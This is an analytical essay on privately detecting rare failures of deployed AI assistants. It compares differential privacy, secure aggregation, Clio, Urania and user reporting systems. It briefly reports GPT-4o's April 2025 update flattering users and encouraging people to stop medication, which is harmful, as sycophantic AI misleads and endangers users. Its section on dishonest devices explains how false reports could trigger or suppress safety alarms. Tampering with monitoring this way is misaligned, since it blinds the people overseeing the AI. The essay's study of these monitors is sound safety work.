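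*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) announced a Google system in which each phone sends its encrypted data in a single message. A server can add up the encrypted values without decrypting them, which also adds up their keys. A small committee of other phones holds the information needed to decrypt the sum, which includes noise for differential privacy. The server does this work inside a trusted execution environment. Someone who broke into that environment would still find only encrypted values and the final noisy sum.

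The announcement does not name its protocol, but the protocol closely resembles the one in *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), and Raykova is an author of both the announcement and the paper. In Willow, ordinary devices send one message whenever they are ready, while committee members work before and after the collection. *DisAgg* (2026) counts two rounds of setup and two of decryption for the committee members, so their phones still have to be available repeatedly.

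*WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) closes a gap in Willow's security proof concerning attackers who derive their own encrypted message from somebody else's. It also reduces the checking a committee must do, which in Willow grows in proportion to the number of devices. It supports 8 million devices, close to the 10 million in the example, and a committee member can check the aggregation in under a second. The server stores 4 bytes for each device instead of 1.5 kilobytes, which for 10 million devices reduces the total from 15 gigabytes to 40 megabytes. It is unclear how much of this work is in Google's own system.

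Google plans to use the system for SafetyCore, an Android component that supports safety features on the phone, such as protection from unwanted content. This is close to the problem of counting AI failures, because Google wants to know how often its safety classifiers are right without seeing the content they examined. Gascón and Raykova write that the system will let engineers measure the classifiers' "true positive" rate, but they do not explain how a phone would know that an alert was correct. The user's response might give a clue, but people dismiss correct warnings and accept wrong ones. If a classifier misses something, the user gets no alert to respond to.

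The announcement gives no ε, error rates or detection results, and Google does not appear to have published any since, so there is no way to tell whether the system could detect a fault affecting 1 in 100,000 phones. It is also unclear exactly what the phones will send. IlSoftware.it's *Android introduce la scansione locale delle immagini*, which discusses Android documentation updated in August 2026, reports Google's position that SafetyCore sends neither the content nor the classification result to Google's servers. Gascón and Raykova say that the new analytics will use metadata indicating how effective the tools are. These statements could both be true if the metadata leaves out the results, or if Google means that it never receives an individual result in readable form. Users would need a published access policy to find out which.

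### Dishonest devices

So far we have assumed that any false reports are mistakes. But a competitor might want to cause a false alarm, and someone who has tampered with the assistant might want to suppress a real one. Either could do this by deliberately sending false reports, without breaking any encryption.

Under randomised response at ε = 1, each "yes" adds 1.58 to the estimate, so about 5,750 unaffected devices that always send "yes" raise it by 9,100, which is the alarm threshold. For any ε, dividing the threshold by the weight of one "yes" gives the number needed:

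3 · √n · e^(−ε/2)

With 10 million devices, the attacker never needs more than 9,500 of them, however strong the privacy. This number grows only with the square root of the fleet size, so the attacker needs a smaller share of a larger fleet. Without extra noise from devices, a central count at ε = 1 has a threshold of 6.2, so six false reports raise an alarm about 40% of the time, and seven raise one nearly 80% of the time.

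| Arrangement at ε = 1 | Standard deviation of the count | Who could expose the answers | False "yes" reports needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response alone | 3,030 | Nobody, if the device's software is sound | 5,750 |
| Shuffling (δ = 10⁻⁸) | 7 | The shuffler and the developer together | about 21 |
| Secure aggregation, with noise from the devices | 1.4 | All the servers together | 6 or 7 |
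| Trusted execution environment | 1.4 | The chip maker, or anyone who can break into the processor | 6 or 7 |

The table seems to contradict the main research on this subject. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) concludes that local collection is far more vulnerable to manipulation than central collection. If m of n people lie about their data but follow the protocol, they can shift an estimated share by m/n, but choosing their noisy messages directly lets them shift it by about m/(εn). A local report depends only weakly on the true answer, so the collector has to magnify every report, including the false ones, to recover the signal.

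At ε = 1 the extra distortion is modest, since a device that sends a chosen "yes" adds 1.58, while one that only lies about its input adds 1. At ε = 0.1 a chosen "yes" adds 10.5. The researchers prove that no local method can avoid this if each device sends its message without seeing the others'. The problem grows with the number of possible answers. With d categories, m devices can distort the overall distribution by about m√d/(εn). If devices at ε = 1 chose from 10,000 descriptions of what went wrong, about 1% of the devices could make the results meaningless.

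Thousands of dishonest devices distort a local estimate more than a central one, but a handful cannot set off a local alarm, because the noise hides their reports as well as real failures. Any system that reliably detects eight real failures will also react to eight invented ones. Using a noisier system to resist false alarms would therefore make little sense, because it would also miss real failures.

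Detector errors also raise the number of false reports an attacker needs. With the detector described earlier, the alarm threshold has to be at least 300 above the usual weekly level, so an attacker would need a few hundred devices rather than seven.

Suppressing an alarm is harder than causing one. With local reports at ε = 1, a device that always sends "no" lowers the estimate by 0.58, so cancelling 9,100 failures takes about 15,600 devices. In a central count with validity proofs, the lowest possible report is 0, which an unaffected device would send anyway, so the attacker would have to control the devices on which the assistant failed. An attacker who can tamper with the assistant's software may be able to do that by switching off the detector in the same update.

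### What the defences can check

Cheu, Smith and Ullman recommend enforcing correct randomisation, for instance by software attestation, or using cryptographic methods that imitate a central count. In attestation, a phone uses a key built into its hardware to sign a statement that it is running the genuine reporting software. This would stop an attacker from replacing the randomiser with a program that always sends "yes". In local collection at ε = 1, the attacker could then only lie about the input, and would need 9,100 devices instead of 5,750.

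That is a small gain for a large fleet, and a central count has no randomiser on the device to protect. Attestation makes it harder to simulate thousands of phones on one computer, but an attacker can still buy real phones and type anything into the genuine software. Asking the assistant leading questions until the detector flags an answer may be enough. Attestation also excludes people who use old or modified phones, on which the assistant may fail more often.

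If reports are anonymous, the developer cannot tell whether seven of them came from seven people or from one. Rate-limited anonymous credentials let the developer limit how many reports each device can send without identifying the senders. Each week, a device proves to an issuer that it is a genuine phone. The issuer then uses a blind signature to sign a token without seeing the token's serial number. The device later attaches the token to its report, and the collector accepts each token only once. Because the issuer never saw the serial number, it cannot match the token to the device, even if it works with the collector.

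One phone can then send only one report a week, but an attacker with seven phones still has seven tokens. A dishonest issuer could create tokens for devices that do not exist, weakening the protection from shuffling. The system therefore works better if someone other than the developer issues the tokens, or if the noise does not depend on honest devices.

Validity proofs prevent the most efficient attack, in which one device sends 5,000 or −100. Not every aggregation protocol includes them. *OPA* (2024), which presents another one-message protocol, claims input validation as an advantage over Willow. It promises security "with abort", meaning that cheating may stop the computation but cannot corrupt the result. Stopping the count might be enough for someone who wanted to hide a failure.

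Together, these defences can limit each genuine phone to one report a week with a value of 0 or 1, but they cannot show that the report is true. The proof that x(x − 1) = 0 works for a false "yes" as well as a real one, and also when an untampered detector has misclassified a conversation. Even a trusted execution environment that processed the whole conversation could not establish whether a worried patient or somebody trying to trigger an alarm had typed it. If the developer withdrew an update after every alarm without looking at any cases, anyone with enough phones could force a withdrawal, and seven phones would usually be enough with a perfect detector and ε = 1.

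## Finding failures that nobody has named in advance

With private counts, a developer can only get answers to questions it has already written, such as whether the assistant gave dangerous medical advice. These questions often miss new failures. Suppose an update makes the assistant drop decimal points, and it tells 100 people to take 25 milligrams of a drug instead of 2.5. If the developer counts only crashes, insults and encouragement of self-harm, none of its totals will change. To learn of this fault, the developer needs reports that describe the failure instead of giving a "yes" or "no". The simplest description is a short label, such as "decimal point missing from dose", written by the user or by a small model on the device.

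An open list of labels is harder to collect privately than a fixed one. With a fixed list of twenty failures, the developer can publish a noisy count for all twenty every week, including those that never happened, so the presence of an entry reveals nothing about anyone. On an open list, a label appears only if somebody sent it, so a label that mentions a rare drug shows that at least one user takes it, even if no count is published. The developer can't disguise this by publishing a few invented labels. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) points out that the set of possible labels may be infinite, which rules out any useful method that sometimes publishes false ones.

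### Publishing a label once enough people report it

Specialists call this problem private partition selection. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines it as publishing as many of the users' items as possible while protecting everything that any one user contributed. The items come from an unknown and possibly infinite set. The usual solution, described below for failure labels, goes back to research on search logs, which also mix common phrases with revealing ones.

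1. Each device sends at most one label to a trusted party, or to protected hardware that plays the same role.
2. The trusted party counts how many devices sent each label.
3. It adds Laplace noise to each count.
4. It publishes the labels whose noisy counts exceed a threshold τ, together with those counts, and discards the rest.

Publishing a label requires δ > 0, however high the threshold. A label that nobody sent has zero probability of appearing. Adding one sender can multiply that probability by at most e^ε when δ = 0, which leaves it at zero, and repeating the argument gives the same result for any number of senders.

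The threshold follows from the case of a single sender. If she takes part, her label appears when the noise is at least τ − 1, and if she does not, it cannot appear at all. The probability that it appears must therefore be no larger than δ:

½ · e^(−ε(τ − 1)) ≤ δ

Solving for the smallest threshold gives

τ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, τ is 18.7, so a label needs about 19 reporters to appear more often than not. For labels that other people also sent, the Laplace noise limits one person's influence to a factor of e^ε, as it does for any count.

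The table compares this with detecting a failure the developer has already named. Each entry is the number of devices, out of 10 million, that must be affected for a 90% chance of detection. For the named failure, the false-alarm rate is 0.1% a week. The local column assumes the developer has somehow listed a million candidate labels and accepts a 0.1% chance per week that noise alone makes any of them appear. That requires a threshold of six standard deviations.

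| ε | Named failure, noise on the total | Unnamed failure, noise on the total (δ = 10⁻⁸) | One of a million labels, local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79 | 195 | at least 230,000 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 40 | at least 45,600 |
| 1 | 8 | 21 | at least 22,100 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | at least 9,800 |

With a trusted party, leaving the list of labels open requires only 13 more reporters at ε = 1. If all 100 devices in the example send the same label, it will almost certainly appear. Local methods need about a thousand times as many reporters, as well as a list of candidate labels. When Google looked for hijacked homepages in Chrome, it could test only the addresses it had listed in advance.

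A small δ matters more here than for a single count, because every unique label is a separate chance of exposure. Suppose 10,000 devices a week each send a label that no other device sends. With δ at 1 in 100,000, the threshold falls to about 12, but one of these labels is exposed about every ten weeks. With δ at 1 in 100 million, one is exposed about every 10,000 weeks.

The threshold τ also rises quickly if each device may send several labels, because the labels share one privacy budget. With five labels per device and ε and δ each split equally among them, τ is about 98, and the example's 100 failures would pass it only about two times in three. One label per device per week therefore seems a sensible limit.

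A more refined method helps only a little. For one label per person, Harrison and Manurangsi describe the best possible rule, which raises the probability of publication with each additional reporter as fast as differential privacy allows. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, a label with 20 reporters is published 92% of the time, compared with 86% under Laplace noise. But the rule publishes only the label, and they show that releasing a noisy count as well has an unavoidable drawback. A developer deciding whether to withdraw an update would probably prefer the count.

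### Encryption that opens at a threshold

In partition selection, whoever counts the labels must be able to read them. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021, most of them at the browser maker Brave) avoids this by encrypting each report so that it can be decrypted only when enough devices have sent the same value. With a threshold of 20 devices, the system works as follows.

1. The device sends a disguised form of its label to a randomness server, which combines it with a secret key and returns the result. The server does not learn the label, but all devices with the same label obtain the same random number.
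2. From that number the device derives an encryption key, and it encrypts the label along with any extra data, such as the software version.
3. The device also computes a share of the random number. Any 20 different shares are enough to recover the number, while 19 reveal nothing about it.
4. It sends the encrypted report, the share and a tag to the developer's server. Devices with the same label send the same tag.
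5. The server groups the reports by tag. When a group reaches 20, the server combines the shares, recovers the key and decrypts the whole group.

Each share is a point on a curve, a polynomial of degree 19 whose value at zero is the secret. It takes 20 points to determine the curve, because any 19 fit every possible secret equally well. All devices with the same label derive the same curve from the same random number, so their shares can be combined even though the devices never communicate.

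The randomness server is necessary because short labels are easy to guess. Without it, the developer could compute the key for "wrong HIV medication" and use it to open a single report. The developer must therefore not control the randomness server or collude with whoever runs it. The cryptography is fast enough for the developer's server to process a million reports in about 20 seconds.

STAR provides a form of k-anonymity, in which a value becomes readable only if at least k people send it. This isn't differential privacy, because the rule involves no randomness. If k is 20 and an observer knows that exactly 19 other people sent a label, the observer learns that the twentieth person sent it too when it becomes readable. Her report changes the probability that the label becomes readable from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows unless δ is 1.

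An attacker can arrange that situation by sending 19 fake reports with the label "wrong HIV medication" and waiting to see whether a real one opens the group. Davidson and colleagues consider such attacks unavoidable in any system that opens values at a threshold, and do not try to prevent them. Random noise would limit what the attacker learns. With partition selection at ε = 1 and 18 fake reports, the label would appear 24% of the time without the real person's report and 62% of the time with it, so one attempt would leave the attacker unsure.

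STAR also leaks some information about reports that stay encrypted, because their matching tags show the server how many devices share each unknown label. The threshold applies only to the label, so once the server can decrypt a group of reports, it can read whatever each device attached, including a comment that only one user wrote.

Davidson and colleagues argue that systems based on noise need very large user bases, which small developers do not have. This objection is strong for local noise, because with 10,000 devices and ε = 1, even a yes/no question has an alarm threshold of about 290 devices, or 3% of the fleet. It is weaker when noise is added to the total, because about 19 reporters are then enough in a fleet of any size. However, a small developer may have nobody whom its users would trust to count the reports.

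### When people describe one failure differently

Partition selection and STAR both count identical labels. Two users writing about the same fault may choose different words, such as "it told me to take ten times my dose" and "wrong number of milligrams". If the 100 users send 100 different labels, neither method will reveal the fault. Even if they use only ten labels, with ten reporters each, each label has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of passing the noisy threshold at ε = 1. A system therefore has to group the descriptions by meaning before counting them. Language models can do this, and developers have built several systems around them. For rare failures, the most important property of such a system is how it treats a group of only 100 conversations.

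Clio, Anthropic's system (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), works on conversations the company already holds. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software converts the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It then groups nearby embeddings into clusters. A model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any whose description still contains private information.

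To test the grouping, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. The test data may explain part of that drop, because the model that generated the conversations wrote evasively about such subjects.

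To test privacy, they had a model rate text from 1 (identifies one person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and counted text rated 1 or 2 as private. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the raw text was private. That share fell to 1.5% in the summaries, and no cluster description scored below 4. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

These results are encouraging, but they measure whether a description looks identifying to a model. They don't limit what an observer with other knowledge could infer from it. The sample may also have been small for this purpose. If clusters held about 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks among 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees such as differential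 privacy are difficult to apply to rich text, and they rely on several imperfect layers of protection instead. The minimum cluster size has the same weakness as STAR's threshold, because one more account can determine whether a cluster appears.

Sampling and topic clustering are bigger obstacles to finding the decimal-point fault than Clio's minimum cluster size. If 10 million users have 50 conversations a week each, the 100 failures are spread over 500 million conversations. A weekly random sample of a million, the size of Clio's largest published survey of general use, would contain one of them about every five weeks. At Clio's reported cost of about $49 per 100,000 conversations, processing the whole week's conversations would cost roughly $244,000. Even then, clustering by topic would group the 100 wrong answers with far more correct answers about doses, since the users asked the same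 questions. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic therefore runs Clio differently when it looks for abuse. It leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In these runs, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so a detector that judged one conversation at a time would have missed it. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected harms after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections.

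Clio can also find faults in the detectors that other reports depend on. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The researchers had to define "concerning", but they didn't have to name these errors in advance. A developer could look for bad medical advice in the same way, by scoring answers for possible harm and clustering only those with high scores. But keeping the small clusters would remove most of Clio's privacy protection.

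### Urania and the price of a formal guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research, describes a way to produce similar summaries with differential privacy. The software first finds cluster centres with a private clustering algorithm and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters below a threshold. A model then reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes a description from the most frequent keywords without seeing any conversation. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well a model recognises private details. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, consider that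 dependence the main weakness of Clio's approach.

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The ε totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics preserved |
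|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Liu and colleagues call the last setting, ε = 5, "high privacy", although it allows the odds to change by a factor of 148. At ε = 17, the factor is about 24 million. The guarantee applies to a single conversation, not to all of one person's conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 with the least noise to about 300 with the most. Each remaining cluster covers about twelve times as many conversations on average, so small subjects are likely to disappear into larger ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering algorithm drops certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which.

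Even if a small cluster survives, its description may omit the detail that would identify the failure. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system described the cluster as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. A cluster of decimal-point errors might likewise be described as "Health and Medication Guidance", which would not alert readers to the errors.

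Urania can add new terms to its keyword list by using partition selection to find words that many conversations share. But a model then cuts several thousand such words down to about 200, under instructions to prioritise the most common where necessary. A word that 100 people used would pass the private threshold but probably be cut at this later stage, which is meant to keep the summaries accurate. For failure reporting, a developer could instead tell the model to keep unfamiliar words. The privacy guarantee would stay the same, since the words are already safe to publish.

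Noise can also push an empty cluster past the size threshold. Urania then gives the cluster random keywords, and the model describes a subject that nobody discussed. This cannot happen with partition selection, which publishes only labels that somebody sent. An engineer using Urania would have to check whether a surprising cluster was real before acting on it.

Models that compared the two systems' descriptions preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. Knop and Liu suggest that general, frequent keywords can make a summary more focused. However, both systems' descriptions scored poorly, averaging below 1.4 when a model rated them separately on a scale of 1 to 5.

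The practical test of privacy is also weak evidence. Liu and colleagues built sets of 100 artificial conversations, with one sensitive conversation in half of the sets, and tried to tell from the summaries whether it was there. The attack scored 0.58 against the non-private system and 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu conclude that Urania offers significantly stronger protection. But with only 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could easily explain the difference. Urania's privacy proof is a better reason to trust it, though it guarantees very little at ε = 21.

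### Recorder, where a model assigns the labels

Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones avoids clustering by having a model choose the label. If a phone's owner has switched on "Improve for everyone", the phone encrypts some transcripts and sends them to the protected hardware described earlier. There, a small Gemma model sorts each transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". Only a noisy count for each category leaves the hardware, with ε = 1 in the published example. Developers can also have a model answer questions such as "is the user frustrated?" or rate the summaries that Recorder writes (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*).

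Whether a small group of transcripts can be detected here depends on the list of categories. With a fixed list, 100 transcripts in their own category would stand out, since the noise at ε = 1 is only a few units. But a fault that nobody anticipated has no category of its own, so its transcripts would be counted under "health" or "other". Cheu and colleagues say that the system also supports counts over an open list, where the software has to discover the categories privately. A developer could then have the model describe in a few words what went wrong, and publish each description that enough people's transcripts produced. The descriptions would be more likely to match if the same model and prompt produced them all than if users wrote their own. Telling the model to use a standard form, such as the type of error followed by the subject, would also help.

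The model would still have to detect the error. Recorder's Gemma model is small, at 4 billion parameters, and may not identify 25 milligrams as a dangerous dose of a particular drug. But the developer can change the question without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the noise limits each upload's influence whatever the model's answer is. If frustration rose among people who asked about medicines, the developer could have the model answer a narrower question about the following week's transcripts.

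The privacy unit in this system is one upload, yet Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder result as having "user-level ε = 1". Both can be true if each phone contributes only one upload to the result, because protecting that upload protects everything the user contributed. If a phone contributes more than one, the privacy losses add up, and Cheu and colleagues warn that anyone who wants a weekly guarantee per user has to schedule the uploads carefully. The user-level claim therefore depends on how often phones upload as well as on the code in the protected hardware. Google plans to put a consistent identifier inside each encrypted upload so that the software can group each person's data and limit its influence on the result.

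### Systems meant to hide what is rare

The systems above lose rare reports as a side effect of protecting people, but some products are designed to lose them. Apple explains in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) how it learns which prompts people type into Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji. It asks phones whose owners have opted in whether they have seen a particular text fragment. A phone may answer truthfully, name a different fragment at random, or report no match. Apple sets the noise in these answers so that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it, and promises that unique or rare prompts stay hidden.

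This suits Genmoji, because Apple wants to improve the pictures that many people ask for, and a prompt that only one person typed is more likely to be private than useful. For failure reports, the same setting could hide all 100 cases in the example. Apple does not give an ε or the number of phones it polls, so readers can't tell how much of the protection comes from the noise and how much from keeping the answers anonymous.

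For longer texts, such as emails, Apple writes artificial messages and sends their embeddings to phones. Each phone compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails, then reports which artificial message is closest, with noise added. Apple can then write variations on the messages chosen most often and repeat the process. A developer could adapt this to failures by writing artificial examples of bad answers. An unexpected failure would count towards the nearest example, and further rounds might gradually produce examples closer to it, but only if enough people had experienced the failure to affect the noisy totals.

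*AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes suppressing rare values to stop outsiders from extracting knowledge from a language model's logs. The system adds noise to common values, as RAPPOR does. It publishes no individual estimates for values below a chosen frequency, and Gaikwad claims that these values have "effective zero-ε" local privacy. He tested the design only in a toy simulation, mainly with 1,000 users and 20 categories per field.

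AlignDP does not meet the definition of local differential privacy at ε = 0, which requires a device to have the same probability of sending each message whatever its true value. In AlignDP, a device with a rare value sends that value without randomising it. Gaikwad's proof limits how likely a rare value is to look common in a sample of users, but it does not limit what a single message reveals. The limit is also loose. With the simulation's 1,000 users, a threshold of 1% and rare values held by 0.25% of users, his formula limits the chance of telling one rare value from another to no more than 89%. On 10 million devices, the same threshold would hide any failure that affected fewer than 100,000 of them.

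## From an alarm to a case that can be investigated

Suppose the private count shows about 100 cases of dangerous medical advice. If the developer also collects labels, it may learn that many of them involve a missing decimal point. It still doesn't know what the users asked, what else they had told the assistant, or whether anyone took the dose. Engineers can withdraw the latest update as a precaution, but to find the cause they will probably need at least one of the conversations. If the failure happened to only one person, there will probably be no alarm.

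### Failures that deserve an investigation at the first case

The limits of private counting lead to a short argument.

1. Some failures are so serious that the developer should investigate the first case.
2. Differentially private output cannot reliably reveal a single case.
3. Differentially private output alone is therefore not enough for those failures.

A single bad answer from an AI system may mean little because answers vary by chance, whereas in aviation one crash has long been enough to start an investigation. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, point out that developers can fix ordinary software from one bug report but need several examples of the same error to recognise a systematic failure in an AI system. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*,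 likewise write that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the whole system.

Both points concern what a developer can conclude from one case, and the developer can get more examples by investigating it. With the transcript, engineers can put the same question to the assistant 1,000 times. If it gives the wrong dose 300 times, a single report has led them to a systematic fault. If it never does, they can be 95% confident that the assistant makes this error on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attempts, which may still be too often if many people ask the question. The list of failures to investigate this way has to be short, because a developer who investigated every rude answer would have no time left for cases involving deaths.

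The proof given earlier shows that private output can't reliably reveal a single case at any ε small enough to protect people well. But it doesn't rule out detecting the fault that caused the case. An assistant that drops decimal points in drug doses may also drop them in recipes and currency conversions, and a private count of those harmless errors could expose the fault before anyone takes a wrong dose. This only works if the developer counts such errors and the fault causes many of them, and a mistake about one rare drug might show up nowhere else.

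With that exception, the conclusion holds, but the word "alone" matters because differential privacy does not stop people from telling the developer what happened. A user who sends in a transcript gives up her own protection for that conversation, but everyone else in the count keeps the same guarantee. Whether this solves the problem depends on how many affected people would send transcripts, and which ones.

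### Systems that collect reports from users

Cabrera and colleagues tested an early version of this idea using what they called crowdsourced failure reports, short texts in which users describe how or why an AI system went wrong. For their main test, they trained a model to tell with over 99% accuracy whether people in photographs were wearing glasses, and paid online workers to describe its mistakes. Their software, Deblinder, placed similar descriptions close together. A developer could then guess at a pattern, look for more pictures that fitted it, and test the model on them. Ten AI practitioners who tried the software found consistent failures, and retraining the model on more data of the kinds it got wrong improved it.

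Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the method suits tasks in which users understand the input and see the output directly. Anyone can tell whether a person is wearing glasses, but a patient who asks how much of a drug to take usually can't tell that an answer of 25 milligrams is wrong.

Dai and colleagues propose a more permanent arrangement called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences to an administrator, who combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern appears. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a regulator or campaign group. A developer knows when each update went out and can reverse it, but may prefer to ignore the reports. An outsider can apply public or legal pressure, but knows little beyond what the reports contain. In June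 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no such public mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

The main example is an update that OpenAI released in the third week of April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained on social media that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not recognised the problem before release, and withdrew the update by 29 April, about a week later. Users found a serious fault quickly without any formal reporting system.

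But the fault was unusually easy to find this way, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, because it seemed to affect everyone and the flattering answers were funny enough to share. At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental-health crises in relatives who had apparently developed spiritual delusions through ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparable response from OpenAI to those accounts. They suspect that individual stories look less like evidence of a general problem than thousands of similar posts do, though they also note that withdrawing an update would not have solved this problem. A hundred wrong doses would be more like the Reddit cases, because few of the people affected would know about the error and fewer would post about it.

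A formal system can look for patterns that never attract attention on social media. Dai and colleagues take the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, as a model. Its administrators compare the number of reports of a side effect with the number they would expect anyway, and investigate further if there are too many. When Covid-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later found from VAERS reports that the higher risk seemed to be confined to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysing the reports by age and sex from the start could have shown this sooner.

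Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply. Individual customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from the database as a whole. An AI developer needs to examine reports both individually and together. Reading each one is the only way to catch a failure that deserves attention the first time it is reported, and comparing them reveals faults that look trivial one at a time.

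Existing reporting channels are hard to use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 of them, run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the channels let people report anonymously. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard fields for its version or for whether the person had used it through a website, an app or another company's product. Developers told the researchers they need those details to fix a fault.

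FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, produces one report that a person can send to many organisations. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system refers the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it requires only six fields and offers up to 30, depending on the earlier answers. People can create and download a report without identifying themselves, and the system keeps no central store of reports that could be stolen. Users control who sees their information, but the system does not disguise it, so anyone who receives a report can read everything in it.

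FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. When it launched in July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether it increases the number of reports. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and the people who tried early versions were security researchers reporting flaws they had already found. That is good preparation for serving researchers, but it is weak evidence of whether a patient who got a wrong dose would find the form or know there was anything to report.

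### How many users have to agree

Users who agree to share in advance don't need to notice a failure. If the detector on their device flags a conversation, the device sends it to the developer. Suppose 2% of users have agreed to this, and the people who suffer the failure are as likely to have agreed as anyone else. If the detector misses nothing, the chance of receiving at least one transcript from k affected users is

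1 − 0.98^k

For the example's 100 failures, that is 87%. With five failures, it is only about 10%.

| Share of users who agree | 1 person affected | 5 affected | 20 affected | 100 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of receiving a transcript of a single case equals the share of users who agree, so a developer who wanted to catch nine in ten isolated cases would need nine in ten users to agree. If 2% agree, it takes 114 cases to have a 90% chance of receiving a transcript, whereas a central private count at ε = 1 can detect eight. A developer with both systems could therefore often have an alarm and no transcript to explain it.

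The developer could also recruit a panel of 300,000 users, or 3% of the fleet, whose devices report failures without noise. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the panel would have three failures a week on average. The chance of a week with none is e^(−3), or 5%, so if a week passes without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. These figures assume that the panel is representative and the detector is reliable.

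An imperfect detector does less damage in the panel than in a private count. The detector described earlier would lower the chance of catching a failure from 95% to 93% and wrongly flag about 300 of the panel's devices each week. In the fleet's total, false flags hide the real ones because nobody can examine individual flags. The panel's members have agreed to let somebody read their flagged conversations, and at ten minutes each, 300 conversations take about 50 hours. One or two reviewers could do that every week, although even clinicians would disagree about some of the answers. Over several months, the reviewers could also estimate what share of the flags in the fleet's total are real.

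An unrepresentative panel is a more serious problem. Suppose all 100 failures happen to older patients who take blood thinners, and only 0.5% of these patients join the panel, compared with 3% of all users. The chance that the panel includes any of the 100 falls to 39%. A week without failure reports would then give the developer false confidence about the safety of the people in most danger.

Dai and colleagues cite studies showing that different groups report different kinds of problems at different rates, and mention statistical methods that can estimate or correct for this. Such methods can improve an estimated average by giving more weight to members of under-represented groups, but they cannot provide a transcript from a patient who never joined. The developer would do better to invite users at random, check who accepts, and recruit more people from the groups for whom a mistake would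 be most dangerous.

### Victims, bystanders and pressure

Some people will never report a failure because they believed the answer or died as a result of it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents, and recommends combining it with mandatory reports from organisations and reports from the public. Other people can sometimes report on the victim's behalf. Dai and colleagues suggest that a reporting system for ChatGPT could accept reports from users' friends and families. A pharmacist could also file a report when a patient asks for ten times the usual dose. These people may know what happened without having the transcript, and it is unclear whether a relative has the right to share it.

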